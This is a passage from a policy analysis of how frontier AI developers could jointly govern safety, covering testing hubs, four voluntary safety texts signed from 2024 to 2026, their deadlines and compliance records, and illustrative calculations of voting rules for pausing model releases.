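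A hub's staff numbers can affect competition between its members. Suppose each of the five developers releases a model every three months and each review takes 30 days. The hub then has 20 reviews a year, with an average of about 1.6 under way at once (600 review days divided by 365). If it hires enough staff for two at a time and all five developers finish a model in the same week, two get their results after 30 days, two after 60 and the last after 90, so whoever sets the order decides which company reaches the market first.

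The founders could avoid this by paying for spare staff or by reviewing models strictly in order of arrival. Spare staff are expensive in quiet months, though, and a strict queue encourages developers to submit unfinished models early to hold a place. The hub could limit early submissions by sending a developer to the back of the queue if it makes large changes to its model after submitting it.

Publishing test results is the easiest way for a hub to put pressure on developers, and it matters most when the hub can't impose fines. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) kept its grades private, which probably made plant managers more open with inspectors, but it could rely on a regulator with the power to close plants. An AI hub without a regulator behind it has less reason to keep failures private. It could publish a result for every model on a fixed date: passed, failed or inconclusive.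 The inconclusive category would prevent an unclear test from looking like a pass. The hub could still keep details of a dangerous capability private.

The authority also needs the right to publish without permission from the company concerned. AP notes that developers can limit the access of the outside evaluators they invite, or stop using them. If A can do the same to the authority, its staff will know that a harsh report could end their access. The membership contract could discourage A from withdrawing access by requiring the authority to announce any withdrawal within a week.

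### Smaller and open-weight developers

Many critics worry more that a hub will be too hard on everyone else than that it will be too gentle with its founders. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that in December Sacks accused Amodei of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that giants can afford and start-ups can't. He was objecting to Amodei's proposals for legislation, which include mandatory risk assessments and audits, but the argument also applies to an industry hub. Sacks wrote that these requirements are fixed costs, which a large developer can absorb easily if it sells a single family of models. They don't suit the many small models that businesses adapt for their own use.

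In the fee example, suppose testing one model costs 2 units on top of the hub's fees. A would spend 0.4 per cent of its revenue on testing its single model family. If E sells ten customised models and has to test each one, it would spend 20 units out of a revenue of 30.

Hassabis answers part of this objection by exempting every model below the frontier. If none of E's ten models reaches the threshold, E pays nothing for testing. But if one reaches it later, E would owe 2 units, or 6.7 per cent of its revenue, for a test that hardly affects A's budget. The hub could avoid this by funding tests from fees that rise with revenue. This is better than permanently exempting small companies, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer is small.

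The threshold itself is harder to settle. Suppose A's best model scores 100 on the hub's benchmarks this year, and E's reaches 100 next year, when A's scores 150. If the threshold is four-fifths of the best score, it will have risen to 120 and E's model will be exempt. If the threshold is fixed at 100, E will have to submit its model, and so will many more developers as they catch up. E's model will be as capable as A's was a year earlier. It may be somewhat less dangerous if people have since fixed the weaknesses found by testing A's model, but the hub shouldn't assume that they have. Hassabis wants the benchmarks updated regularly but doesn't say which kind of threshold he prefers.

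Open-weight developers can't expect to stay below the threshold either. According to Kahn, the Chinese company Moonshot surprised the industry in July with Kimi K3, a model that nearly matched the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Safety advocates have long worried that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could reach open models within 18 months, and that no government could then control them. He would therefore apply the same thresholds to open and closed models.

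This is a reasonable answer on safety, but it doesn't settle who writes the rules. 李 reports that some in the industry fear the planned authority could become a barrier to entry and leave open-weight developers with little say over its standards. Zuckerberg rejects the approach and thinks each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, according to ETV Bharat. His alternative would not solve the free-riding problem.

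One way to judge the accusation of capture is to look at what the first standards require of the founders. The large developers already publish model cards (documents that describe a model's abilities and tests) and spend heavily on computer security. If the authority required only these things, A and B would carry on as before while E had to hire staff to catch up. A rule that made A delay a release or repair a model would be much better evidence that the founders meant to improve safety. It would also help the authority answer the charge that it exists to keep rivals out, which could cause it trouble under competition law.

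Developers abroad have still less reason to accept the authority's rules. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* points out that access to the US market is the only incentive Hassabis offers them, and that China wants a global AI organisation open to all countries instead of one led by the United States. Kahn thinks a strict American test could become a standard elsewhere, much as many countries rely on the US drug regulator's decisions. He adds that the test wouldn't cover a model built for a foreign army, because its makers would never try to sell it in America. The planned authority can't offer or withhold market access unless a law gives it that power. Even then, Americans could download an open-weight model from a server abroad.

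## Agreeing one text among many developers

A hub's rules apply only to developers that accept them. Many developers can accept the same rules by signing a common text, and they have signed four important ones since 2024. Companies from North America, Europe and Asia signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice with a safety chapter for the most capable models. Six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, and the Paris Call followed in November.

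| | Seoul commitments | EU safety chapter | White House Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 16 companies, later 20 | About two dozen signed the code, but few of them train models that the chapter covers | 6 companies and the US president | 10 companies, 6 states and 4 civil-society groups |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework with risk thresholds | Assess and reduce severe risks, and report to the EU's AI Office | Set up four layers of internal and outside checks | Open models to independent evaluation and share warnings |
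| Deadlines | One, in February 2025 | Several, some of only a few days | Announced two months after signing | None |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody | AI Office | Auditors that each company chooses | Nobody so far |

### Who signed which text

| Developer | Seoul | EU safety chapter (list of August 2025) | Accord | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
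| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| xAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Zhipu (China) | Yes | No | No | No |

Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. The other ten or so developers are split between the two texts, so neither could be the basis for a coalition of all the leading companies. Chinese participation has shrunk. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but no Chinese developer signed either of the 2026 texts.

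NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026) lists all the Paris signatories. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. The civil-society groups are LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri. Not all ten companies compete at the frontier; Synthesia, for example, makes video avatars.

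BetaKit reported that the American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign. Some governments came to the meeting without signing. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports that the leaders of Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain took part, as did the US Treasury secretary, and that the European Union had no official representative there. Britain's absence from the list of signatories is awkward because they plan to rely on the international network of testing institutes that Britain coordinates.

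### Applying the four texts to one model

If developer A trains a model that can break into well-defended computer systems by itself, what A has to do next depends on which text it signed.

Under the Seoul commitments, A should already have published thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable. It has promised not to develop or deploy a model if it can't bring the risk below its threshold. Signatories also promised to assign responsibility for safety inside the company, with enough resources, and to monitor whether their safeguards remain adequate (AI Seoul Summit (2024)). The promise not to deploy is the strictest in the four texts, but each developer chooses its own threshold, so B could release the same model under a looser threshold and still comply.

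The EU safety chapter leaves A less to decide. It covers models that pose what EU law calls systemic risk, which the law presumes once training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The chapter has ten commitments. Among other things, A agrees to analyse the model's risks, usually with outside evaluators, decide whether they are acceptable, and send the AI Office a report by the time it releases the model in Europe. A still makes the first decision, but it has to explain that decision to a regulator. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still show in some other way that it meets the underlying legal duties.

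The Accord's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, each company accepted four duties:

1. It monitors its models during training and deployment for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and makes sure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
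3. An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

A's monitoring should therefore detect the model's hacking ability. But the auditor judges whether the monitoring works, not whether the model is safe enough to sell. A could have excellent controls, learn exactly how dangerous its model is, and release it after a repair that only A considers sufficient. None of the four duties requires A to warn B or publish the auditor's findings. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies did not agree on a common auditor or a single way of testing.

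The signatories did agree to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices, which is the only thing the Accord requires them to do together. The Accord's opening principle is that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. This is close to Zuckerberg's position and may help explain why Meta signed. Some of the measures were ones the companies already took or had promised, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

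The Paris signatories promised more openness. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), under their text A would publish its model's abilities, limits and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate it, and have a way to shut it down. The evaluators would look especially at cyberattacks, at nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, and at loss of control. Non-sensitive results would go into a public repository in a standard format, so B could compare A's model with its own. None of the other three texts provides for this comparison.

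Governments took on duties in Paris too. They plan to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers and have promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm. The Cato Institute, an American think tank that generally favours light regulation, criticised the Accord for lacking anything similar. It argues that the companies know what they have to do, but not when the government may intervene or which sanctions it may use.

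However, A would also decide when to use its own shutdown mechanism. Diario Huarpe's *Regulación de la IA* points out that the Paris Call creates no international authority that can order a halt, and that a model running on many servers is hard to stop anyway. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the text lacks means of enforcement.

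### Deadlines

The Seoul signatories had only one deadline, which was to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. That summit was the obvious occasion to check who had done so, but the governments there merely wrote "we note the voluntary commitments" in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* criticised the hosts for ignoring the Seoul promises in favour of promoting French technology companies. Outsiders could still count how many companies had met the deadline, but no one enforced it, so a company that missed it had little to fear.

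Many deadlines in the EU chapter start from an event. A developer that learns its model may have been involved in a serious incident has two days to report major disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. An AI Office official can check whether a developer met such a deadline without judging whether its safety work is "adequate".

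The Accord had no dates when the companies signed it. On 3 December 2026 they met the government's AI task force and set some, which CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
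| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

This is progress, because on 1 January anyone can ask each of the six companies for the name of its auditor. But the auditors may start a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. If each company then writes its own, the auditors will apply six different sets of standards, and company B will learn little from a clean report on company A. The companies could use their regular meetings to agree on one set before the end of January.

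The Paris Call has no binding deadlines. Its signatories could probably open the public repository sooner than they could agree on a common way to evaluate models, and a date for the repository would have been easy to add.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

The Accord and the Paris Call are too recent to score. The most detailed evidence on such promises concerns companies' 2023 voluntary commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses a scoring guide based on the eight commitments to rate 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over 50 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy a model. The average in this area was 17 per cent,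 and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

A company that scores zero may still protect its weights but keep its defences private so as not to help thieves. A study of public documents can't distinguish this from neglect. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* reports that MIT Technology Review examined the same pledges in summer 2024 and found some progress on cybersecurity and insider threats, but less on public reporting of what models can do. It adds that the companies may have done this work for reasons other than the pledge. Nobody knows what they would have done without it, so even a high score is weak evidence that a common text changes behaviour.

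The Seoul promise to publish a framework is easier to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers published frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that had signed by then. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published one before Seoul. The summit probably contributed to this increase, although new laws in Europe and California also gave companies a reason to write frameworks.

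*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies gave no figure for how much risk they would accept and no clear point at which they would pause development. The 65 criteria are stricter than anything the companies signed in Seoul, so a low score doesn't prove a breach. The scores also cover only what companies wrote, not what they did. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52 per cent, so developers could improve a lot by agreeing to adopt one another's best clauses.

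No one has had the authority to rule on disputes about the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro more than a month before publishing detailed safety information, according to TIME's *60 U.K. Lawmakers Accuse Google of Breaking AI Safety Pledge* (2025). Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The Seoul text requires openness but sets no deadline, so both sides could cite it in their support.

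There is more serious doubt about the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risk stays above the threshold. The Seoul text doesn't make this promise depend on what competitors do, but Anthropic's policy on pausing and OpenAI's policy on safeguards both include exceptions that do. The companies could answer that the Seoul text lets them revise their own thresholds. If so, they can release themselves from the strictest promise in the text whenever they want.

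### Many members or demanding duties

A smaller group of signatories might have accepted stricter duties. *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, studies how states that want different amounts of cooperation should build a common organisation. If the reluctant states are there from the start, they hold everyone to a modest level. The paper argues for starting with the few states that want the most cooperation and admitting others when they are ready to accept more. The organisation may end up with the same members either way, but it will cooperate more deeply if it grew in stages.

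Suppose, for example, that the five developers disagree about how long outsiders should test a new model before release. A wants 60 days, B 45, C 30, D 20 and E 5. Any change to the rule needs the votes of four-fifths of the members.

If all five developers start together without a rule, A, B, C and D will vote for longer testing until the period reaches 20 days. D won't support going further, which leaves three votes, one short of the four needed. If A and B start alone, they can agree on 45 days. C, D and E can join later, one at a time, and will each want a shorter period. But even together they have only three of the five votes, so the rule stays at 45 days.

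An agreement that starts with only A and B does worse than the wide agreement until at least one more developer joins, unless A and B's models are so much more dangerous than the others' models that testing them matters most. If each developer releases one model, five developers with a 20-day rule provide 100 days of testing, while A and B provide 90 with their 45-day rule. Their total rises to 135 days when C joins and to 225 with all five. C needs a reason to accept 15 more days than it wanted, such as customers who insist on membership.

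The Seoul commitments fit the theory well. They had the widest range of developers, and the companies could agree on strict wording only because each could set its own thresholds. How strong a text can be depends on the least willing company that its sponsors feel they need, so even a small group may agree to little. The Accord has only six companies and still commits them to little. Zuckerberg of Meta and Huang of Nvidia had reportedly opposed a federal standards body in July, and both signed the Accord in September. They could probably sign because the text left each company in charge of its own safety. In Paris the sponsors went ahead without Google and Meta, and the text goes further on independent evaluation and publication.

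Paris was still not the kind of start that Downs, Rocke and Barsoom have in mind. The text is open to everyone, and the founders' duties are so vague that any newcomer could meet them. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI is closer, because its three founders could agree on demanding rules and then require later members to accept them, though they may not do so. They would also have to accept competition from developers that had not yet joined.

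Europe avoided much of the problem by passing a law first. A developer can decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but the legal duties still apply while it sells a covered model in Europe. Reluctant companies therefore had less power to weaken the code by threatening not to sign, although they could still lobby while experts drafted it.

Michael Gilligan challenged the general rule in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), showing that the trade-off depends on the assumption that all members must adopt the same level of policy. If a text allows different levels, A can promise 60 days and E only 5, without E's membership weakening A's promise. Companies had this freedom under the Seoul commitments, and nine of them published their first frameworks afterwards. But nothing in such a text pushes E to promise more, and A may not want to test for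 60 days while E sells a less tested rival. Different levels therefore suit duties that hardly affect competition, such as publishing a framework, while a promise to delay a release works better as a common rule among fewer members.

### What a standing body adds

Unlike a standing body, a text has no staff, money or procedure for changing its rules unless its signatories provide them. Only the EU code clearly has all three, and the government behind it provides them.

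| | Staff | Budget | Way to change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | None | None | None |
| EU safety chapter | AI Office | Public money | AI Office can organise a review of the code |
| White House Accord | None of its own, but a government task force follows progress | None announced | Companies update standards at regular meetings, with no known voting rule |
| Paris Call | None, but signatories will study a mechanism for cooperation | None announced | None announced |

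The Frontier Model Forum is a useful comparison because developers created it as an organisation from the start. It has its own staff and board, and its members pay for it. According to Anthropic's *frontier model forum*, the founders required members to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in 2024. The founders defined frontier models as those that exceed the abilities of the most advanced existing models. Read literally, this definition would exclude a company whose models only matched the most advanced ones.

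The Forum has most of the institutional structure that the Seoul text lacks, including staff and a budget, but its members did not give it the power to stop a release. Staff and a budget make it more likely that somebody notices when a company misses a deadline, and they give members a place to fix bad definitions, but, as the Forum shows, they don't make the members' duties demanding.

A text without a body also depends on its sponsor's continued interest. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 companies whether they would keep the commitments they had made to the Biden White House. Only some, including Inflection AI, explicitly said they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. The Accord has the same weakness, since the only people known to be following its progress work for the current administration. AP reported that Trump wanted a committee of about ten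 people to "watch over the whole enterprise", which might help if its members could stay on under another president.

The Cato Institute also asks what would happen if a new frontier developer didn't sign the Accord. Courts might eventually treat the four duties as the standard of care for the whole industry, but that could take years, and smaller companies would have had no say in rules that might one day apply to them. Signatories accept in the text that it may make sense to turn the duties into law over time, and the Federal Trade Commission may be able to act against a company that breaks a public promise, but neither gives a new developer a reason to join now.

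The five developers could set up a small body to administer their text at little cost. For example, they might hire two people to collect each member's documents and publish a quarterly list of which members had met which deadlines. The text could expire after two years unless the members renewed it, which would give them a fixed date for repairing weak clauses and admitting new members. The text must also state how many members have to agree to a change. Otherwise the most reluctant member can claim that nothing may change without its consent.

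## Dividing votes and veto rights

Founders have to specify how many members must agree to each kind of decision, including admitting a member, changing a standard, declaring a model unsafe, starting a pause, ending one and expelling a member. A single rule for all of these is easy to write, but it will probably be too strict for some and too loose for others.

### Who decides in each arrangement

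Unless the founders agree otherwise, these parties would most naturally decide:

| Decision | Pair (A and B) | Hub | Common body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit a member | A and B together | The hub, under its own criteria | Members, by vote |
| Change a standard | A and B together | The hub's board | Members, by vote |
| Declare a model unsafe | The tester, or an arbitrator in a dispute | The hub's testers | The body's testers, or members by vote |
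| Start a pause | Each for itself, unless the agreement obliges both to stop | The hub, if its contracts with members allow it | Members by vote, or a test result |
| End a pause | A and B together | The hub, after new tests | Members, by vote |
| Expel a member | Either, by ending the agreement | The hub's board | The other members, by vote |

A veto lets one member block a decision, so its effect depends on what the members are voting on. If five developers must agree unanimously to pause, any one of them can block the pause, so the least worried member decides. If all five must agree before developer A may release a model, any one of them can block the release, so the most worried member decides.

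A member can also have a veto that is not written into the agreement. If a pause is pointless without a particular member, that member can block it by not pausing. If votes are unequal, one member may have enough of them to stop any motion.

Giving competing developers a veto over admission is risky. In the early years of the United Nations, the Soviet Union often used its Security Council veto to keep out new members (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*). A developer with the same power could keep a rival from using the coalition's safety tools. It would be safer to publish admission criteria and have a neutral person apply them.

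### How many votes should start a pause?

Suppose each developer judges independently, voting to pause with probability 0.7 when a pause is warranted and 0.1 when it isn't. These figures, like those for developers A to E below, are illustrative.

| Votes needed to pause | Warranted pause happens | Needless pause happens |
|---|---|---|
| A hub deciding alone | 70% | 10% |
| Either member of a pair | 91% | 19% |
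| Both members of a pair | 49% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 99.8% | 41% |
| Two of five | 97% | 8% |
| Three of five | 84% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 53% | 0.05% |
| All five | 17% | 0.001% |

A hub would probably judge better than a single developer, since it sees everyone's tests, so its row may be too pessimistic.

The best rule for the five depends on how bad each mistake is. Suppose a pause is warranted in one out of ten votes. Requiring two votes instead of three then lowers the expected harm if missing a warranted pause is more than about 5 times as bad as pausing needlessly. Requiring one vote instead of two lowers it only if missing a warranted pause is more than about 104 times as bad. Someone who fears an irreversible catastrophe might think it is that much worse, but the calculation leaves out the chance that members lose patience with false alarms and leave.

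Developers are unlikely to judge independently, since they may all read the same test report. If they always voted alike, a warranted pause would happen 70 per cent of the time and a needless one 10 per cent, however many votes the rule required. If they voted alike half the time and independently otherwise, a three-vote rule would change those figures to 77 and 5.4 per cent. Five votes based on one report are worth little more than one vote, so a coalition may gain more from a separate test than from another voter.

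They may not vote honestly either. A has a release to protect, and its rivals gain time to catch up if A has to stop. With three votes needed, dishonest voting changes the results as follows:

| How members vote | Warranted pause happens | Needless pause happens |
|---|---|---|
| All five honestly | 84% | 0.9% |
| A always against | 65% | 0.4% |
| A always against, B always for | 78% | 2.8% |
| A always against, B and C always for | 91% | 19% |

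The extreme rules do far worse. If one vote is enough to trigger a pause, B can stop A whenever it likes, and if a pause needs all five votes, A can block every pause. The founders can also encourage B to vote more honestly by ensuring that a pause stops B's comparable work too. This works less well for E, which may be so far behind that it has no comparable work to stop.

### Weighted votes

A large developer may want more votes than a small one, because it pays more of the fees and loses more revenue in a pause. Suppose developer A has 40 votes, B 30, C 15, D 10 and E 5, and a motion needs 60 to pass.

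A member's number of votes is a poor guide to its influence. One common measure of influence is the Banzhaf index, which John Banzhaf published in 1965. It is calculated by listing every group of members that could pass a motion and counting how often each member's departure would make the group fall short. Here 12 groups reach 60 votes. A is essential to 10 of them, B to 6, C to 4, and D and E to 2 each. A member's power is its share of these 24 cases.

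| Developer | Votes | Power if a motion needs 60 | Power if a motion needs 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 42% | 41% |
| B | 30 | 25% | 41% |
| C | 15 | 17% | 6% |
| D | 10 | 8% | 6% |
| E | 5 | 8% | 6% |

D has twice as many votes as E but no more power. If a motion needs 75 votes, A and B each hold a veto, because the others have only 60 votes without A and 70 without B. Either can then block a pause if the motion is to pause, or a release if the motion is to allow one. C might support the higher threshold because it believes this protects small members, and then lose almost two-thirds of its power. The founders also need to check the effect of small changes to the threshold. A has no veto at 60, because the other four members have exactly 60 votes between them, but it gains one at 61.

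A member can hold votes and still have no influence on the result. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, give the example of four members with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes who decide by simple majority. The member with 2 votes can never change the result, and the other three have equal power.

Other measures of voting power can give different answers. According to *Mathematical Properties of the Banzhaf Power Index*, the Shapley–Shubik index counts the orders of support in which a member is pivotal. For the five developers, it gives the same shares as the Banzhaf index when a decision needs 60 votes, but gives A and B 45 per cent each when it needs 75.

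Gelman and colleagues point to a more basic problem with the Banzhaf index, which assumes that everyone votes as if by tossing a coin. They tested this assumption on American and European elections and rejected it because it predicts too many close results in large electorates. A board of five is a different setting, but its members don't vote at random either. If they did, A's vote would decide 62.5 per cent of motions that need 60 votes. If the motion is for a needless pause, and each of the others supports it with probability 0.1, A's vote decides only about 12 per cent of such motions.

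Alliances can matter even more. If A and B always vote together, their 70 votes pass anything that needs 60, so C, D and E have no influence, even though the index puts their combined power at a third. The founders should use the index to find accidental vetoes and votes that can never change the outcome, then separately work out which members are likely to vote together.

### Unanimity or majority

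In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock weigh the harm a member expects from decisions it opposes against the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm shrinks as more members have to agree, and disappears under unanimity, because each member can then block any decision. The time and effort rise steeply near unanimity. If a decision needs three of five votes and C asks too much for its support, the others can turn to D. If it needs all five, any member can hold out for concessions, as E could under the minimum participation clause.

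| Members who must agree (illustrative) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from unwanted decisions | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cost of reaching agreement | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 10 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 12 |

Requiring three votes is best here. If the possible harm were three times as large, the totals for one to five votes would be 30, 19, 11, 8 and 12, and requiring four would be best. Buchanan and Tullock likewise expect people to insist on near-unanimity when a decision could take away their property, but not for most ordinary public business. A coalition might therefore require a simple majority to revise a reporting form and four votes to expel a member.

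Buchanan and Tullock's argument for unanimity is that it protects a member from what the group does to it. It doesn't protect developer B from an accident at developer A, which is just as likely after a motion to pause fails. Buchanan and Tullock recognise that private conduct can also harm others, which is why people hand decisions to a group. Requiring unanimity for pauses would give up much of the protection that the developers formed the coalition to get.

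*Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli, working paper 2003, final version 2006) gives a better reason for unanimity, which is that nobody can force the losers of a vote to comply. In its model, a joint action works only if every member takes part, and members vote without knowing how much it will burden the others. Under unanimity, no member has to act against its own interest, so the members need no enforcement. Under majority rule, an outvoted member complies only if it would lose more from the end of future cooperation than it would gain by refusing now.

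Suppose each of five developers gains 3 units from a pause, but loses 1 unit if it favours the pause and 5 if it opposes it. Each developer is equally likely to be for or against the next pause. If three are in favour, a pause gives them a net gain of 2 each and the other two a net loss of 2 each, so the group gains 2 overall. If only two are in favour, a pause leaves the group 2 worse off. Requiring three votes is therefore the best rule if everyone obeys it. It gives each developer an average net gain of 0.375 units per decision, compared with 0.0625 under unanimity.

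But an outvoted developer saves 2 by ignoring the vote. If this ends cooperation for good, it will comply only if it values the next decision at least 84 per cent as much as the same decision today. Requiring four votes raises that figure to 89 per cent, because ignoring the vote still saves 2 while the average gain from staying in falls to 0.25. If members value the next decision at less than 84 per cent, unanimity is the best rule they will keep. Maggi and Morelli conclude that a compromise between the ideal majority and unanimity is never best in their model.

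Majority rule is easier to sustain if members make decisions often, expect to remain members and usually agree. Maggi and Morelli also find that some organisations do best with unanimity on sensitive matters and majority rule on technical ones. The European Union does roughly this, requiring unanimity to set foreign policy and admit new members.

This is discouraging for AI developers because a pause is the most sensitive decision and the one where unanimity works worst, at 17 per cent in the earlier example. If a government could enforce the result, the difficulty would disappear and majority rule would be best under the model's assumptions. Compensation could also help. If C, D and E outvote A, they could cover part of what A loses, but A would then have a reason to oppose even a pause it wanted. The model also assumes that members choose the rule before they know which side they will be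 on. A already knows that it is likely to lose most from a pause, so it would probably demand more protection than the model suggests.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the opposite danger, which they call the unilateralist's curse. When several people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, even if they all want only what is best for the world. Suppose releasing a certain kind of model would do 1 unit of net harm, and each developer's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. By their formula, one developer would wrongly favour release 16 per cent of the time. The chance of release is 58 per cent if any of the five can go ahead alone, but about 3 per cent if they all obey a majority vote.

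If one member can block a joint action, the same problem occurs in reverse, because the most pessimistic estimate decides. The curse is therefore an argument against both kinds of veto and for a rule between them. The curse is worse when a mistake is irreversible. A coalition can lift a pause, but nobody can recall an open-weight model, which is a reason to let fewer than half the members start a pause.

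Bostrom and colleagues leave open who should vote. They imagine five countries that could each cool the planet. Four would respect a vote, but the fifth would go ahead whatever the result. It may be fairer to exclude the fifth, and the threat of exclusion gives it a reason to comply. A coalition could similarly suspend the vote of a member that has given notice to leave. They warn that a vote limited to those able to act may be biased towards action, because people who thought the idea harmful may never have acquired the means to carry it out. A coalition that allocated votes in proportion to computing power would have this bias, since a developer that had slowed down out of caution would have fewer votes.

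*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that independent action has often benefited the world. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their principle. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War and would probably have lost a vote among the officials who had access to them. A coalition can accommodate this objection by voting only on what binds other members. Any developer should remain free to pause its own work or to say publicly that the majority is wrong.

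### Starting and ending a pause under different rules

The founders can use different rules to start and end a pause. For example, two of the five could start one, and after 30 days of new tests, four votes could end it. If the members judge the new evidence independently and as accurately as before, this gives a better result than a single vote that needs three.

| Rule | Warranted pause still in force after 30 days | Needless pause still in force after 30 days |
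|---|---|---|
| Three votes to start, no review | 84% | 0.9% |
| Two votes to start, four to end | 94% | 0.7% |

Needless pauses start more often, in 8 per cent of cases, but most last only 30 days. However, any two rivals can start a pause and keep it going. A limit of perhaps 90 days, with three votes needed to extend a pause beyond that, would reduce this danger. When a pause is justified, the limit would also give A a deadline to show that it has fixed the model or persuade the others that it doesn't need to.

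The coalition could also let a failed test start the pause without a vote, as in coordinated pausing. B then can't invent an objection to A's model, and A can't talk the others out of acting. The members still have to agree on the test and the passing score, but they can do so before they know whose model will fail first. They would still need a vote for dangers that nobody thought to test for. They would also need a rule for tests that a developer doesn't run. Treating a missing result as a failure after a fixed number of days would probably be enough.

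A could give evidence and then recuse itself from votes about its own model, but this safeguard works only if a pause then needs fewer votes. If a pause still needs three votes, A's absence has the same effect as its vote against, and the chance of a warranted pause stays at 65 per cent. If two of the remaining four votes are enough, that chance rises to 92 per cent, with needless pauses at 5 per cent. The text should therefore state how many votes a pause needs when a member is absent.

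Recusing A doesn't stop B and C from voting against a competitor. If they always support a pause and the rule requires three of the four remaining votes, either D or E can complete the majority alone, and needless pauses happen 19 per cent of the time. Independent directors can dilute B and C's votes. Adding three who are all as accurate as an honest developer, and requiring four of the seven votes, cuts the chance of a needless pause to 8 per cent and raises the chance of a warranted one from 91 to 97 per cent. This assumes that the directors really are independent.

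### Voting rules at existing AI bodies

Little is public about how AI companies vote in the bodies they already share. Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes an operating board of representatives from the member companies, which oversees the executive director, but does not specify how many of them must agree on a decision. Applicants must give evidence that they can work at the frontier, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*. This requirement makes it harder to exclude a qualified rival, although much depends on who judges the evidence.

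Press accounts of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI have reported no voting rule, so outsiders cannot tell whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic could block a decision alone. The accounts do give details about people. For example, Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* adds the investor David Friedberg to the candidates for chair.

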